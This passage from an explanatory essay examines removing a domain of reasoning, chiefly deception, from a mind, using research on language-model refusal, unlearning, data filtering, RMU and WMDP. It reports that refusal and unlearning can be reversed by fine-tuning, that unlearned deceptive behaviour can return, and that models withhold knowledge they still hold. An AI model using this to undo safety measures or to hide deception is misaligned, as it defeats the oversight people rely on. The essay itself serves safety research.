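# Removing a domain of reasoning from a mind: what it costs in related knowledge and in defence

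## What it means to remove a domain of reasoning

Excision is the removal of a mind's capacity to reason in some domain, so that the mind cannot reason there even if it wants to. For example, a mind that can edit itself might consider removing its ability to reason about deceiving others. It can still work out what a listener believes, which falsehood the listener would accept, what evidence would expose the falsehood and how to hide that evidence. Reasoning about deception is then the target domain, the body of knowledge or reasoning that the mind intends to lose.

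The mind could have several motives for giving up reasoning about lying. Others may inspect its thoughts and treat a plan to lie as seriously as a lie. It may fear temptation if it expects that lying will someday benefit it greatly. Or it may want to reassure its partners, who would value an inability to lie more than a promise not to. To satisfy inspectors, the mind only needs to stop having the thoughts, but to reassure partners it needs to lose the capacity in a way that is hard to reverse, because they gain little from a change it could quickly undo.

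George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes people who close a subject to themselves. The ruling Party watches its members for signs of disloyalty, and they protect themselves with a habit called crimestop, which Orwell glosses as "protective stupidity". They break off a line of thought just before it turns disloyal, miss awkward analogies, overlook mistakes in reasoning and find heresy tedious. The ability to reason about the subject remains, so this is not excision. Winston Smith, the protagonist, practises crimestop by putting absurd claims to himself and learning not to see the objections, which makes sense only if he can see them. Stopping in time also requires some part of the mind to detect that a line of thought is about to turn disloyal.

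Crimestop is therefore a form of avoidance in which a mind stops a train of thought as it nears a forbidden subject but keeps the capacity to reason about it. The mind can reverse this by giving up the habit, though a habit drilled in from childhood may fade slowly. It is less clear whether such a mind can tell that something is missing. Part of it registers each approach to the subject, but skilled avoidance probably includes not noticing the avoidance. Similarly, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, often ended its reasoning as soon as it began on topics it would not discuss, although it still had the knowledge.

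### How a language model holds what it knows

Most of the direct evidence about removal comes from language models, programs that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. Pretraining is the long first stage, on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is shorter further training on chosen examples, used for instance to make a model follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Knowledge of any one subject is entangled across a great many weights, which *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, names as the key obstacle to removing it.

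Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the text's $N$ tokens, the perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After an edit, higher perplexity on text from the target domain suggests that the edit had some effect, and higher perplexity on ordinary text suggests damage.

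Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, carry a particular distinction. They record the activations for examples of two kinds, such as questions the model can answer and questions it cannot, and fit a weighted sum that is high for one kind and low for the other. If this simple formula also sorts new examples well, the activations carry the distinction, but the model may or may not use it.

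### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

Refusal is declining to use a capacity that the mind still has. A mind that refuses to deceive can work out a lie in full and then not tell it. It knows what it is withholding and can change its policy. In language models, the capacity is sometimes visible in the written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found sensitive keywords in the reasoning that were missing from the answers.

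The omissions that *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents are thus a matter of withholding and not of ignorance.

Developers usually install refusal by fine-tuning, which teaches a model to avoid certain outputs without necessarily removing the ability behind them, as Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) note in *RippleBench*. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced this difference in OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. The model's moral understanding formed during pretraining and survived all later training. Refusal was a small, late addition, and the model judged moral questions about as well without it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can therefore reverse refusal easily.

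Unlearning is further training or direct editing meant to delete knowledge from a trained model. The developer supplies a forget set of material from the target domain and a retain set of material the model should handle as before. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training updates on the forget set, which makes the true next token less probable. Used alone, it can badly damage the whole model. Developers therefore often minimise a sum, $L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, where $L_{\text{forget}}$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, $L_{\text{retain}}$ falls as it gets better on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term.

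A model that unlearns a topic should keep every fact outside it, but there are far too many to list, so the retain set can only be a sample. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the retain set therefore in effect defines what the model forgets. The paper distinguishes under-forgetting, where knowledge resurfaces once someone rephrases the question, from over-forgetting, where the model also loses unrelated knowledge. A mind unlearning deception would likewise have to decide which of its ideas about other people's beliefs belong to lying and which it wants to keep.

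Ren and colleagues

 define success by comparison with a model that never saw the forget set: the unlearned model should give the same outputs as one retrained from scratch without it. Unlearning seldom gets that far. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks outcomes on three levels, from suppressed behaviour through weakened knowledge to true forgetting, and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

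How much knowledge seems to remain in a model after unlearning depends on the test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and checks for a stronger response to it. The adapted test reads a model's activations to see which answer to a multiple-choice question the model recognises as correct. When eight models were instructed to hide what they knew, the test still found the right answer with 70 to 87 percent accuracy, compared with 28 to 40 percent for questions they could not answer. After unlearning, recognition fell to the level of a question the model had never known, so by this test unlearning differs from refusal.

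Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with invented facts that the model had unlearned, kept or never seen. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the activations for the kept and never-seen facts were still close together, while those for the unlearned facts had moved far away. Putting a question about unlearned material next to an ordinary question also spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. These findings are compatible with Dingeto's result if unlearning can cut off the answer and still leave the question recognisable as one of a special kind. A mind in that condition would keep a trace of the removal, but nobody has shown that it could use the trace to identify what had been removed.

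Unlearning is often easy to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining. In some of the studies that Ren and colleagues review, training on other, harmless data brought the lost knowledge back.

Data filtering keeps material on the target domain out of training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons. A keyword list picked out suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a trained classifier then decided which to discard. The strictest filter dropped about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights each, withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after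 training. The researchers saw no harm to unrelated abilities. The models lacked stored knowledge of the subject, but they could still answer questions about it when given a passage that contained the answer.

Reversing filtering means teaching the model the subject for the first time. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that this takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards. Glarou and Jaggi made the subject even harder to teach by interleaving gradient ascent with pretraining on filtered data. With this method, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. However, a mind that is thinking of giving up deception has already learned to deceive, so it could filter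 only what a successor is taught.

It is unclear whether that successor would know that it lacked something. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested language models on obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of which the models had never learned. In three models, a linear probe on the activations separated known from unknown facts with scores between 0.89 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet one of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, admitted ignorance on only 5 percent of the English questions it could not answer, compared with about half of the Arabic ones. These gaps were in scattered facts, and a whole missing domain might be easier or harder for a model to notice.

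### Collateral loss and defensive loss

Collateral loss is damage to knowledge or skill outside the target domain. For example, a mind that removes its reasoning about deception may also lose its sense of what other people already know and what they could infer from a careless remark. It needs that sense to keep a friend's secret, even when keeping it involves no lie.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, saw a machine version of this. They worked with two models that answered factual questions correctly when asked neutrally but affirmed falsehoods under pressure, for example when their standing instructions told them to keep the user happy. One method trained the models to respond under pressure just as they had responded without it. Deception almost vanished. But the models began to behave as though their instructions were absent: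 they stopped following harmless ones, stopped keeping secrets and stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna

 call this context blindness, and standard tests of ability missed it. It was also avoidable. When they trained the models to acknowledge the pressure and then answer honestly, and added harmless uses of the instructions to the retain set, deception fell from between 50 and 67 percent to between 1 and 2.5 percent, and the other skills stayed at their old level.

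Defensive loss is a reduced ability to recognise, predict or counter the target reasoning when others use it. Suppose a dealer offers the mind a painting with forged papers. Before the edit, the mind could have asked how it would fake such papers itself, then checked the places where a forger would take shortcuts. After the edit, it cannot ask that question, and it buys the painting. A more precise edit might have spared the friend's secret, but it would not help with the dealer if planning a fraud and catching one use the same reasoning, which is the central claim of the dual-use argument.

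### Language models as evidence

Experimenters can remove one subject from a language model and compare the result with the original, or train two models from scratch that differ only in whether their training data included the subject. They can also read the activations, try to reverse the change and repeat the experiment. Nobody could do these things to a person, and studies of people who happen to lack some kind of knowledge rarely have such a clean comparison.

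The comparison between model unlearning and a mind that edits itself is weak in at least two ways. First, the developer, not the model, chooses the forget set, whereas a mind that edited itself would know why it had removed a subject, could leave itself a note naming it, and might later have the strongest reason to restore it. Second, the experiments on reversal mostly concern an outsider who has the weights and the right data, so they have little bearing on whether a mind would rebuild a way of thinking because it kept running into problems that needed it.

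The other weakness is that most experiments remove facts rather than ways of reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter with multiple-choice questions about biology, and they suspect that how well filtering works depends on what is being removed. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can find. Propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, don't require precise knowledge, and filtering doesn't seem to prevent them in the same way. Reasoning about deception also looks hard to filter out, because it draws on an ordinary understanding of what people believe and want, and examples of it are common in novels, court reports and children's stories. If so, experiments on facts probably understate the damage that removing reasoning about deception would do.

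Tang and Khanna come closest to the case of the self-editing mind, since they set out to remove deception itself. But they removed the models' readiness to deceive under pressure and deliberately left their knowledge alone. After the edit, the models still represented the pressure internally, and ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the old behaviour, which suggests that they had not lost the capacity to deceive.

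## Why a domain of reasoning has no clean edge

Removing one domain of reasoning from a mind usually affects knowledge and skills outside that domain, for three independent reasons. The remaining facts may imply the deleted ones, so some of them have to be deleted too. The domain may depend on a skill that harmless tasks also need. And in a neural network, the numbers that represent one concept partly represent others.

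### Facts that imply one another

In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a restricted way that makes its predictions less accurate. If this exclusion is reflectively stable, meaning that it would survive the AI's own examination of its design, the AI also does not want to model that part. Nobody had worked out how to build such an AI, and the obvious difficulty was that most facts are linked to many others.

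Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. But your electricity bill depends on whether there is a freezer down there, and what you eat in February depends on what is in the freezer. Yudkowsky suspects that many simple designs would end up with something that works like a model of the basement, even if it technically isn't one, because the AI needs it to predict everything else.

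The other example is a good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to $3+3+3=9$, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is itself a multiple of 9. This rule, known as casting out nines, works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9:

$$333 = 3\times 99 + 3\times 9 + (3+3+3) = 297 + 27 + 9.$$

The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 333 is a multiple of 9 and is not prime. Suppose the mathematician gives up casting out nines to avoid this conclusion. It can still multiply 3 by $(100+10+1)$ and get $300+30+3=333$, so it would also have to give up multiplying out brackets, or make an exception whenever the result is 333. It would then need more exceptions, because it could work out that $666 = 9\times 74$ and halve both sides to get $333 = 9\times 37$. Somebody could also ask for the next prime after 331, and the mathematician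 would have to rule out 333 to reach the correct answer, 337.

A small derivation graph shows the general problem. Suppose that F follows from A and B together, and also from C alone:

```
A ──┐
    ├──> F
B ──┘

C ─────> F
```

Suppose a mind can derive a fact F either from C alone or from A and B together. Deleting only F achieves nothing, because the mind can derive it again. To hide F, the mind must also delete C and either A or B. If A follows from a further fact D, the mind must delete D as well as A, or delete B instead. Each fact it deletes may also have supported conclusions that it wanted to keep.

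In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can deeply unlearn a fact, meaning that nobody could deduce the fact from what the model retains. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For example, if Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father and Camila Flores's husband, then Wyatt is Camila's child. The same fact follows from Camila being Wyatt's mother.

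Hiding one such relationship could take more than ten deletions. For over half the facts, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions, each just large enough to hide the fact. They then taught the facts about the family to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and tried four unlearning methods on 55 relationships, one at a time. When deducibility was ignored, gradient ascent could remove a single relationship with little other loss. But on average no method removed 80 percent of a minimal set while keeping 80 percent of the other facts. Even that target is lenient, since one surviving member of a minimal set can be enough to make the fact deducible again.

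Choosing carefully which facts to delete helps. Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still deduce it from who their parents are. For each target fact, the researchers searched for chains of facts that led to it and computed a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they had found. A fact had a higher weight if the model was more confident of it. The table gives their results for one unlearning method that also trains on a retain set. The first score in each pair measures how thoroughly unlearning broke the chains, and the second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

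| Facts deleted | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieves most of the forgetting with little extra damage. On Gemma, it preserves the neighbouring facts but leaves many of the chains partly intact. The method can only cut chains that it finds, and in Gemma it found 1,376 valid ones, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. Forgetting also became less thorough as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, and a whole domain would contain far more than 200 facts.

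Confidence is also a doubtful measure of how useful a fact is. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Deleting the fact about Mount Fuji's crater removes one detail, while deleting the general statement would also remove support for conclusions about many other mountains. A model might well be more confident of the general statement, in which case the minimum cut would keep it, but nothing guarantees that a model is surest of the most useful facts.

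### Rebuilding from harmless parts

The same problem arises when the target is an ability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which is often localised, from capabilities, which emerge when many pieces of knowledge interact. A model that has unlearned how to attack a computer system may be able to reconstruct an attack from basic programming concepts. None of these concepts is dangerous on its own, and each has too many good uses to delete. Barez and colleagues therefore argue that unlearning is much better suited to removing particular data, such as someone's private details, than to controlling what a model can do.

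Data filtering does not avoid this problem, because a model can infer what the filter took out. In one experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the rough distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named the city. Afterwards the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. This is close to Yudkowsky's basement. The model was trained only to predict distances well, and it learned the missing fact because that fact improved its predictions. The conditions made this easier, though, since the model already knew a lot about Paris and had thousands of consistent clues. On more complex tasks this kind of inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

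Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested rebuilding more directly. They trained models not to reveal well-known algorithms, 20 in all, and then set programming problems with time limits that required an algorithm as efficient as the missing one. The models could run code and received feedback on failed attempts. Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, mostly the simple ones. One model recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, in 88 percent of attempts, and another did so in 9 percent. When given the steps in words, two of the models produced all 20, so they could still program.

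The nine failures suggest that removal can work when the missing idea is hard to invent. Some of the successful reinventions may have come from leftover memory, since the unlearning may have been incomplete. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion weights, and much larger ones would probably rebuild more. Deception, at least in its simple forms, looks easier than most ideas to reinvent. A mind only has to notice that people act on what they believe, that they often believe what others tell them, and that nothing forces it to tell them the truth. It could put these together, though it may not want to.

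### One skill with many uses

Planning a surprise party for a friend involves the same steps as planning to defraud an investor. The party planner works out what her friend expects to do on Saturday, chooses a story that will bring her to the restaurant, and considers what could give the plan away, such as a cake in a shared fridge, and which guests are likely to let something slip. The fraudster works out what the investor believes about the fund, which story would fit, what document would expose it and who might talk. The two planners differ in their aims and in whether the other person will be glad afterwards.

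Different domains of reasoning also rely on the same abilities, which is a separate problem from inference. Committing fraud and organising a surprise party both require a working model of what someone else believes, even though nobody deduces how to do the first from the second. Deleting that model from a mind removes both abilities. Tasks that involve no deception need the model too. A teacher uses it to work out which mistaken idea led to a pupil's wrong answer, and a doctor uses it to foresee that a patient may hear "the test was negative" as bad news.

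Removing a whole skill leaves a cleaner edge than removing only some of its uses, but more is lost. Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", a hypothetical advanced AI that understands objects and technology but does not model human minds in unlimited detail. Such an AI might be less able to manipulate its users, but it would presumably also be a poor teacher and a poor doctor.

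In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) examined individual neurons in a small language model as it solved maths and programming problems. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming terms also responded to numbers, so removing them could harm both skills. But in another model, the overall patterns of activation for maths and programming questions formed separate clusters. The researchers' most precise method draws a boundary around the cluster for the unwanted skill. When a question falls inside the boundary, the system stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid.

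For most of the skills tested, the method cut performance on the target skill by over 80 percent and on other skills by under 10 percent. It was therefore easy to tell when the model was using a skill, even though the parts it used were shared. However, the method makes the model avoid the skill rather than removing it.

### Overlapping directions in a network

Some overlap between concepts comes from the way networks store them. A layer that outputs $d$ numbers has a $d$-dimensional space of possible outputs. In the simplest picture, each feature (a concept or property the network represents) has its own direction in that space. At most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, but many more fit if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Because the directions are not all at right angles, changing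 one feature can disturb others that are unrelated to it in logic or in use.

Suppose that $u$ is the direction for lying and $v$ is the direction for keeping a surprise, both of length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4. To delete $u$, an editor removes whatever part of each activation lies along it. This turns $v$ into

$$v' = v - (u\cdot v)\,u = v - 0.4u, \qquad |v'|^2 = 1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84.$$

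Deleting the direction for lying removes 0.16 of the squared length of $v$, the arrow for keeping a surprise. This loss may do little harm, because the arrow keeps about 92 percent of its length and points in a similar direction. But a domain of reasoning is unlikely to be a single direction. If the editor deletes six directions at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.4 with $v$, the losses add up to $6\times 0.16 = 0.96$, leaving only 0.04 of the squared length of $v$.

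The editor could protect $v$ by deleting only the part of $u$ at right angles to it, $u - 0.4v$. This leaves $v$ untouched, but 0.16 of the squared length of $u$ remains, because the editor cannot delete all of $u$ without also deleting part of $v$.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies this kind of protection to real models. The method records activations on harmless questions that closely resemble the hazardous ones, finds the main directions they occupy, and edits the model only at right angles to them. In the edited layers, these directions took up about 8 percent of the dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for edits. Accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100 percent, but forgetting varied a lot between models. Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent,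 while Gemma-3-4B's fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. One possible reason is that more of what Gemma needed for the hazardous requests lay in the protected directions, though other explanations also fit. The protection also covers only what the sample of harmless questions represents, so it has the same weakness as a retain set.

Superposition causes only part of the overlap. Ronchetti points out that harmless and hazardous work in fields such as virology use the same vocabulary, and that a model's early and middle layers represent both in much the same way before the two diverge in later layers. More dimensions might relieve superposition, but this second kind of overlap would remain because the two kinds of work really are alike.

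### When an incomplete exclusion is enough

Yudkowsky adds a point that somewhat weakens the examples. Most practical reasons for excluding something would require only a good enough exclusion, not complete ignorance of the excluded part together with perfect prediction of everything else. If you only want to stop an AI from telling burglars what is in your basement, it does no harm if the AI guesses that you own a freezer.

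How much removal is enough depends on why the mind wanted it. A mind that fears temptation may be safe if deceiving someone becomes slow and clumsy, since it would often have time to think better of it. Its partners need a more thorough removal if a single lie could have serious consequences. The model that recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 9 percent of attempts would be bad at any job that needed the algorithm every day, but it could still find it given enough tries. The removal also doesn't have to spare every related skill completely. Losing a few percent of one's skill at planning parties, for example, might be acceptable.

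### Ways of reasoning compared with bodies of facts

In the derivation graph, the letters are facts and the arrows are ways of reasoning. Deleting C blocks one route to F, while deleting the rule behind an arrow blocks every inference that uses that rule. If Wu and colleagues' models had lost the rule that connects husbands, fathers and children, they would have failed to infer relationships in many families besides Camila's. On this picture, a way of reasoning should be harder to isolate than a body of facts.

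It is also harder to specify what to delete when the target is a way of reasoning. A list of facts about Harry Potter can be nearly complete, but a set of examples can only illustrate a way of reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", uses "derived capability" for an ability that a model plausibly acquired from a set of training examples and that extends beyond them, such as a reasoning skill learned from worked solutions. A model may stop reproducing the solutions but keep the skill. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) notes that its method, which breaks a concept into simple statements linking one thing to another, may not capture knowledge of how to do something. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the removal of faulty reasoning patterns and unsafe skills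 as future work.

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to remove facts from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from two such models with a standard method that scrambles a model's activations on the material to be forgotten. The larger model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 76 to 31 percent, not far above chance on four-option questions. But 31 percent of its written reasoning still contained relevant knowledge, and its average accuracy on three unrelated maths and science tests fell from 66 to 49 percent. When the researchers also scrambled the reasoning about hazardous questions, the leaks nearly stopped, but the average on the three tests dropped to 17 percent. The smaller model scored zero on all three. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in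 Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar harm in models that also handle images. Every tested method that changed the weights reduced reasoning ability, although none was aimed at reasoning.

Wang, Fan and colleagues prevented most of this loss by adding a training term that held the activations on worked maths solutions close to their original values. With this term, the averages were 63 percent in the larger model and 53 percent in the smaller one, both within three points of their starting values. So general reasoning and hazardous facts can largely be separated if the training protects the reasoning.

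The separation is less neat close to the target. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) used the same improved method to make a model forget invented authors. On at least 95 percent of questions about those authors, the model's reasoning broke down, for instance into endless repetition, and never reached an answer. This is compatible with the good maths scores, since the maths test measures ability further from the target. The paper's own solution leaves the weights alone. A separate program reads the model's reasoning sentence by sentence, cuts it off at the first sentence that reveals something forbidden, and steers the model towards saying that it doesn't know. The reasoning never broke down with this method, but it is a mechanical version of Orwell's crimestop, the trained habit of stopping short of a forbidden thought.

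None of these experiments tried to remove one way of reasoning while keeping closely related ones, as giving up deception would require. The worked solutions that protected reasoning in Wang, Fan and colleagues' models were about mathematics, while the facts to be forgotten were mostly about biology. To protect related reasoning in a mind that was giving up deception, the examples would have to show good reasoning about other people's false beliefs, and they could teach the mind much of what it was trying to forget.

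## How far the damage spreads when knowledge is unlearned

Facts, skills and internal representations overlap, so removing one domain should do some harm outside it. The amount of harm and how far it spreads depend heavily on the method. Most measurements come from language models made to unlearn hazardous biology or computer security, and many concern two methods, gradient ascent and representation misdirection.

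### Gradient ascent

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" some probability $p$. The loss for that token is $-\ln p$, which is small when the model is confident and grows as $p$ falls. The training algorithm then computes the gradient $g$, a list with one number for each weight that shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Ordinary training moves the weights $w$ a small step against the gradient, which makes "Paris" more likely. Gradient ascent takes the same step in the opposite direction:

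$$\text{training: } w \leftarrow w - \eta g \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } w \leftarrow w + \eta g$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The developer repeats this over the whole forget set until the unwanted answers stop appearing.

The procedure has no natural end, because the loss can keep rising forever as $p$ falls. It rises from 0.7 to 3.0 when $p$ drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and another tenfold drop takes it to 5.3. The formula also doesn't specify how "Paris" should become unlikely. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that the model could lose the fact about France, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer comes after "is".

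They estimated the spillover by comparing gradients. If the weights take a step along the gradient $g_P$ for the Paris fact, the loss on a second fact, with gradient $g_M$, changes by about

$$\Delta L_M \approx \eta\, g_P\cdot g_M = \eta\,|g_P|\,|g_M|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients are equally long, the cosine is the damage to the second fact as a share of the damage to the first. In a small model from Meta's Llama family, the cosine for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 0.84. For facts about what salt and diamonds contain it was about 0.1. For the original fact in German it was 0.54, in Russian 0.16 and in Portuguese only 0.04. A step meant to remove one fact about Paris therefore did far more harm to Madrid than to the same fact about Paris in Portuguese.

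### Representation misdirection and the WMDP benchmark

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on the model's activations partway through the network and leaves the final answer out of the calculation. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, which stays fixed from then on. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. Training then minimises

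$$L = \underbrace{\text{mean}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{hazardous text}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\text{mean}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{harmless text}}.$$

In this formula, $h(t)$ is the edited model's activation at token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the frozen model's, $c$ sets the distance to the meaningless point $c\,u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. As the first term shrinks, hazardous text produces long activations in a random direction, which the later layers cannot use. The retain term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need to change. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has an end point, because the first term reaches zero once the activations arrive at $c\,u$.

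Li, Pan and colleagues tested the unlearning method RMU on their own benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Experts wrote its 3,668 four-option questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need in biology, chemistry or computer security. They mostly chose offensive knowledge, because unlearning defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could get in the way of good uses. In Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the computer security questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. In 2024 this was a big improvement over an earlier method built on gradient ascent, which had cut the general score to 44.7 percent while leaving the biology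 score at 59.5.

The model lost more knowledge close to the target than its general score suggests. It kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but Li and colleagues report that its accuracy fell greatly in virology and computer security, the two subjects most like the ones it had to forget. The general score is an average over 57 subjects, so if they count equally, a fall of 28 points in each of these two would lower it by only about one point.

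Part of the reason was the choice of harmless text for the retain set. RMU worked better when this text was quite unlike the hazardous text, since closely related text tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. Li and colleagues therefore used general encyclopaedia articles, which contain little about where ordinary virology ends and hazardous virology begins. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. They also warned that unlearning computer security might harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggested giving vetted professionals the unedited model.

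RMU has been less effective on some later models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for retained general knowledge, each corrected for guessing. RMU raised the product from 0.28 to 0.40 in Mistral-7B, but made no difference in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B and almost none in Olmo3-7B. Their own variant, which steers activations by angle instead of distance, beat RMU on three of the four models. On Llama it scored zero, which under their definition means the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. A method that removes knowledge precisely in one model can therefore have no effect, or destroy general knowledge, in another of about the same size.

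### Damage at a distance

A test divided into 57 subjects can show that a model got worse at virology, but not how the damage decreases between virology and a distant topic like film history. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench-Bio to measure this. They assigned a topic to each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and used a search engine to rank the Wikipedia articles most similar to that topic. An article's rank is its distance from the target. They then used language models to extract facts from each article and write five multiple-choice questions about them, producing 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

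If the target is influenza B virus, for example, the first ten articles are about other kinds of influenza. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia rank between 10th and 50th, and rhinoviruses, which cause colds, between 50th and 100th. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250th and 500th. Beyond the 500th, the search returns lists of films and articles about a database program.

Rinberg and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8b-Instruct. All of them lowered accuracy sharply at distance 1 from the target, two of them by more than a quarter. Accuracy mostly recovered with distance, but some damage was still visible past distance 50. The methods that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to do more damage at distance 500.

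The curve may exaggerate how far the damage reaches, because an article can be fifth on the list for one target and four hundredth for another, and its loss counts at both distances. Some of the damage at distance 400 is therefore damage to articles closely related to another target. The same rank can also mean a different degree of relatedness in different fields. The 400th article for influenza may still concern viruses, while the 50th for a subject with few articles may already be off topic.

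Knowledge of closely related topics often survived. The models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about topics at distance 1, which Rinberg and colleagues call "the bomb next door". They suspect that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Another possible cause is that some of these topics are related in name only. For example, the closest article to Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used, is about an album of the same name. Questions made from encyclopaedia articles may also be easier than questions written by experts to test specialists' knowledge. Still, the survival of "Paris" in Portuguese suggests that at least part of the gap is real.

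Removal can therefore take out too much and too little at once. The model loses some harmless biology but keeps hazardous facts closely related to the ones it was meant to forget. Similarly, a mind that removed its knowledge of a list of known scams might find ordinary sales talk harder to follow and still be able to devise a scam that was not on the list.

### What share of the damage leaks out

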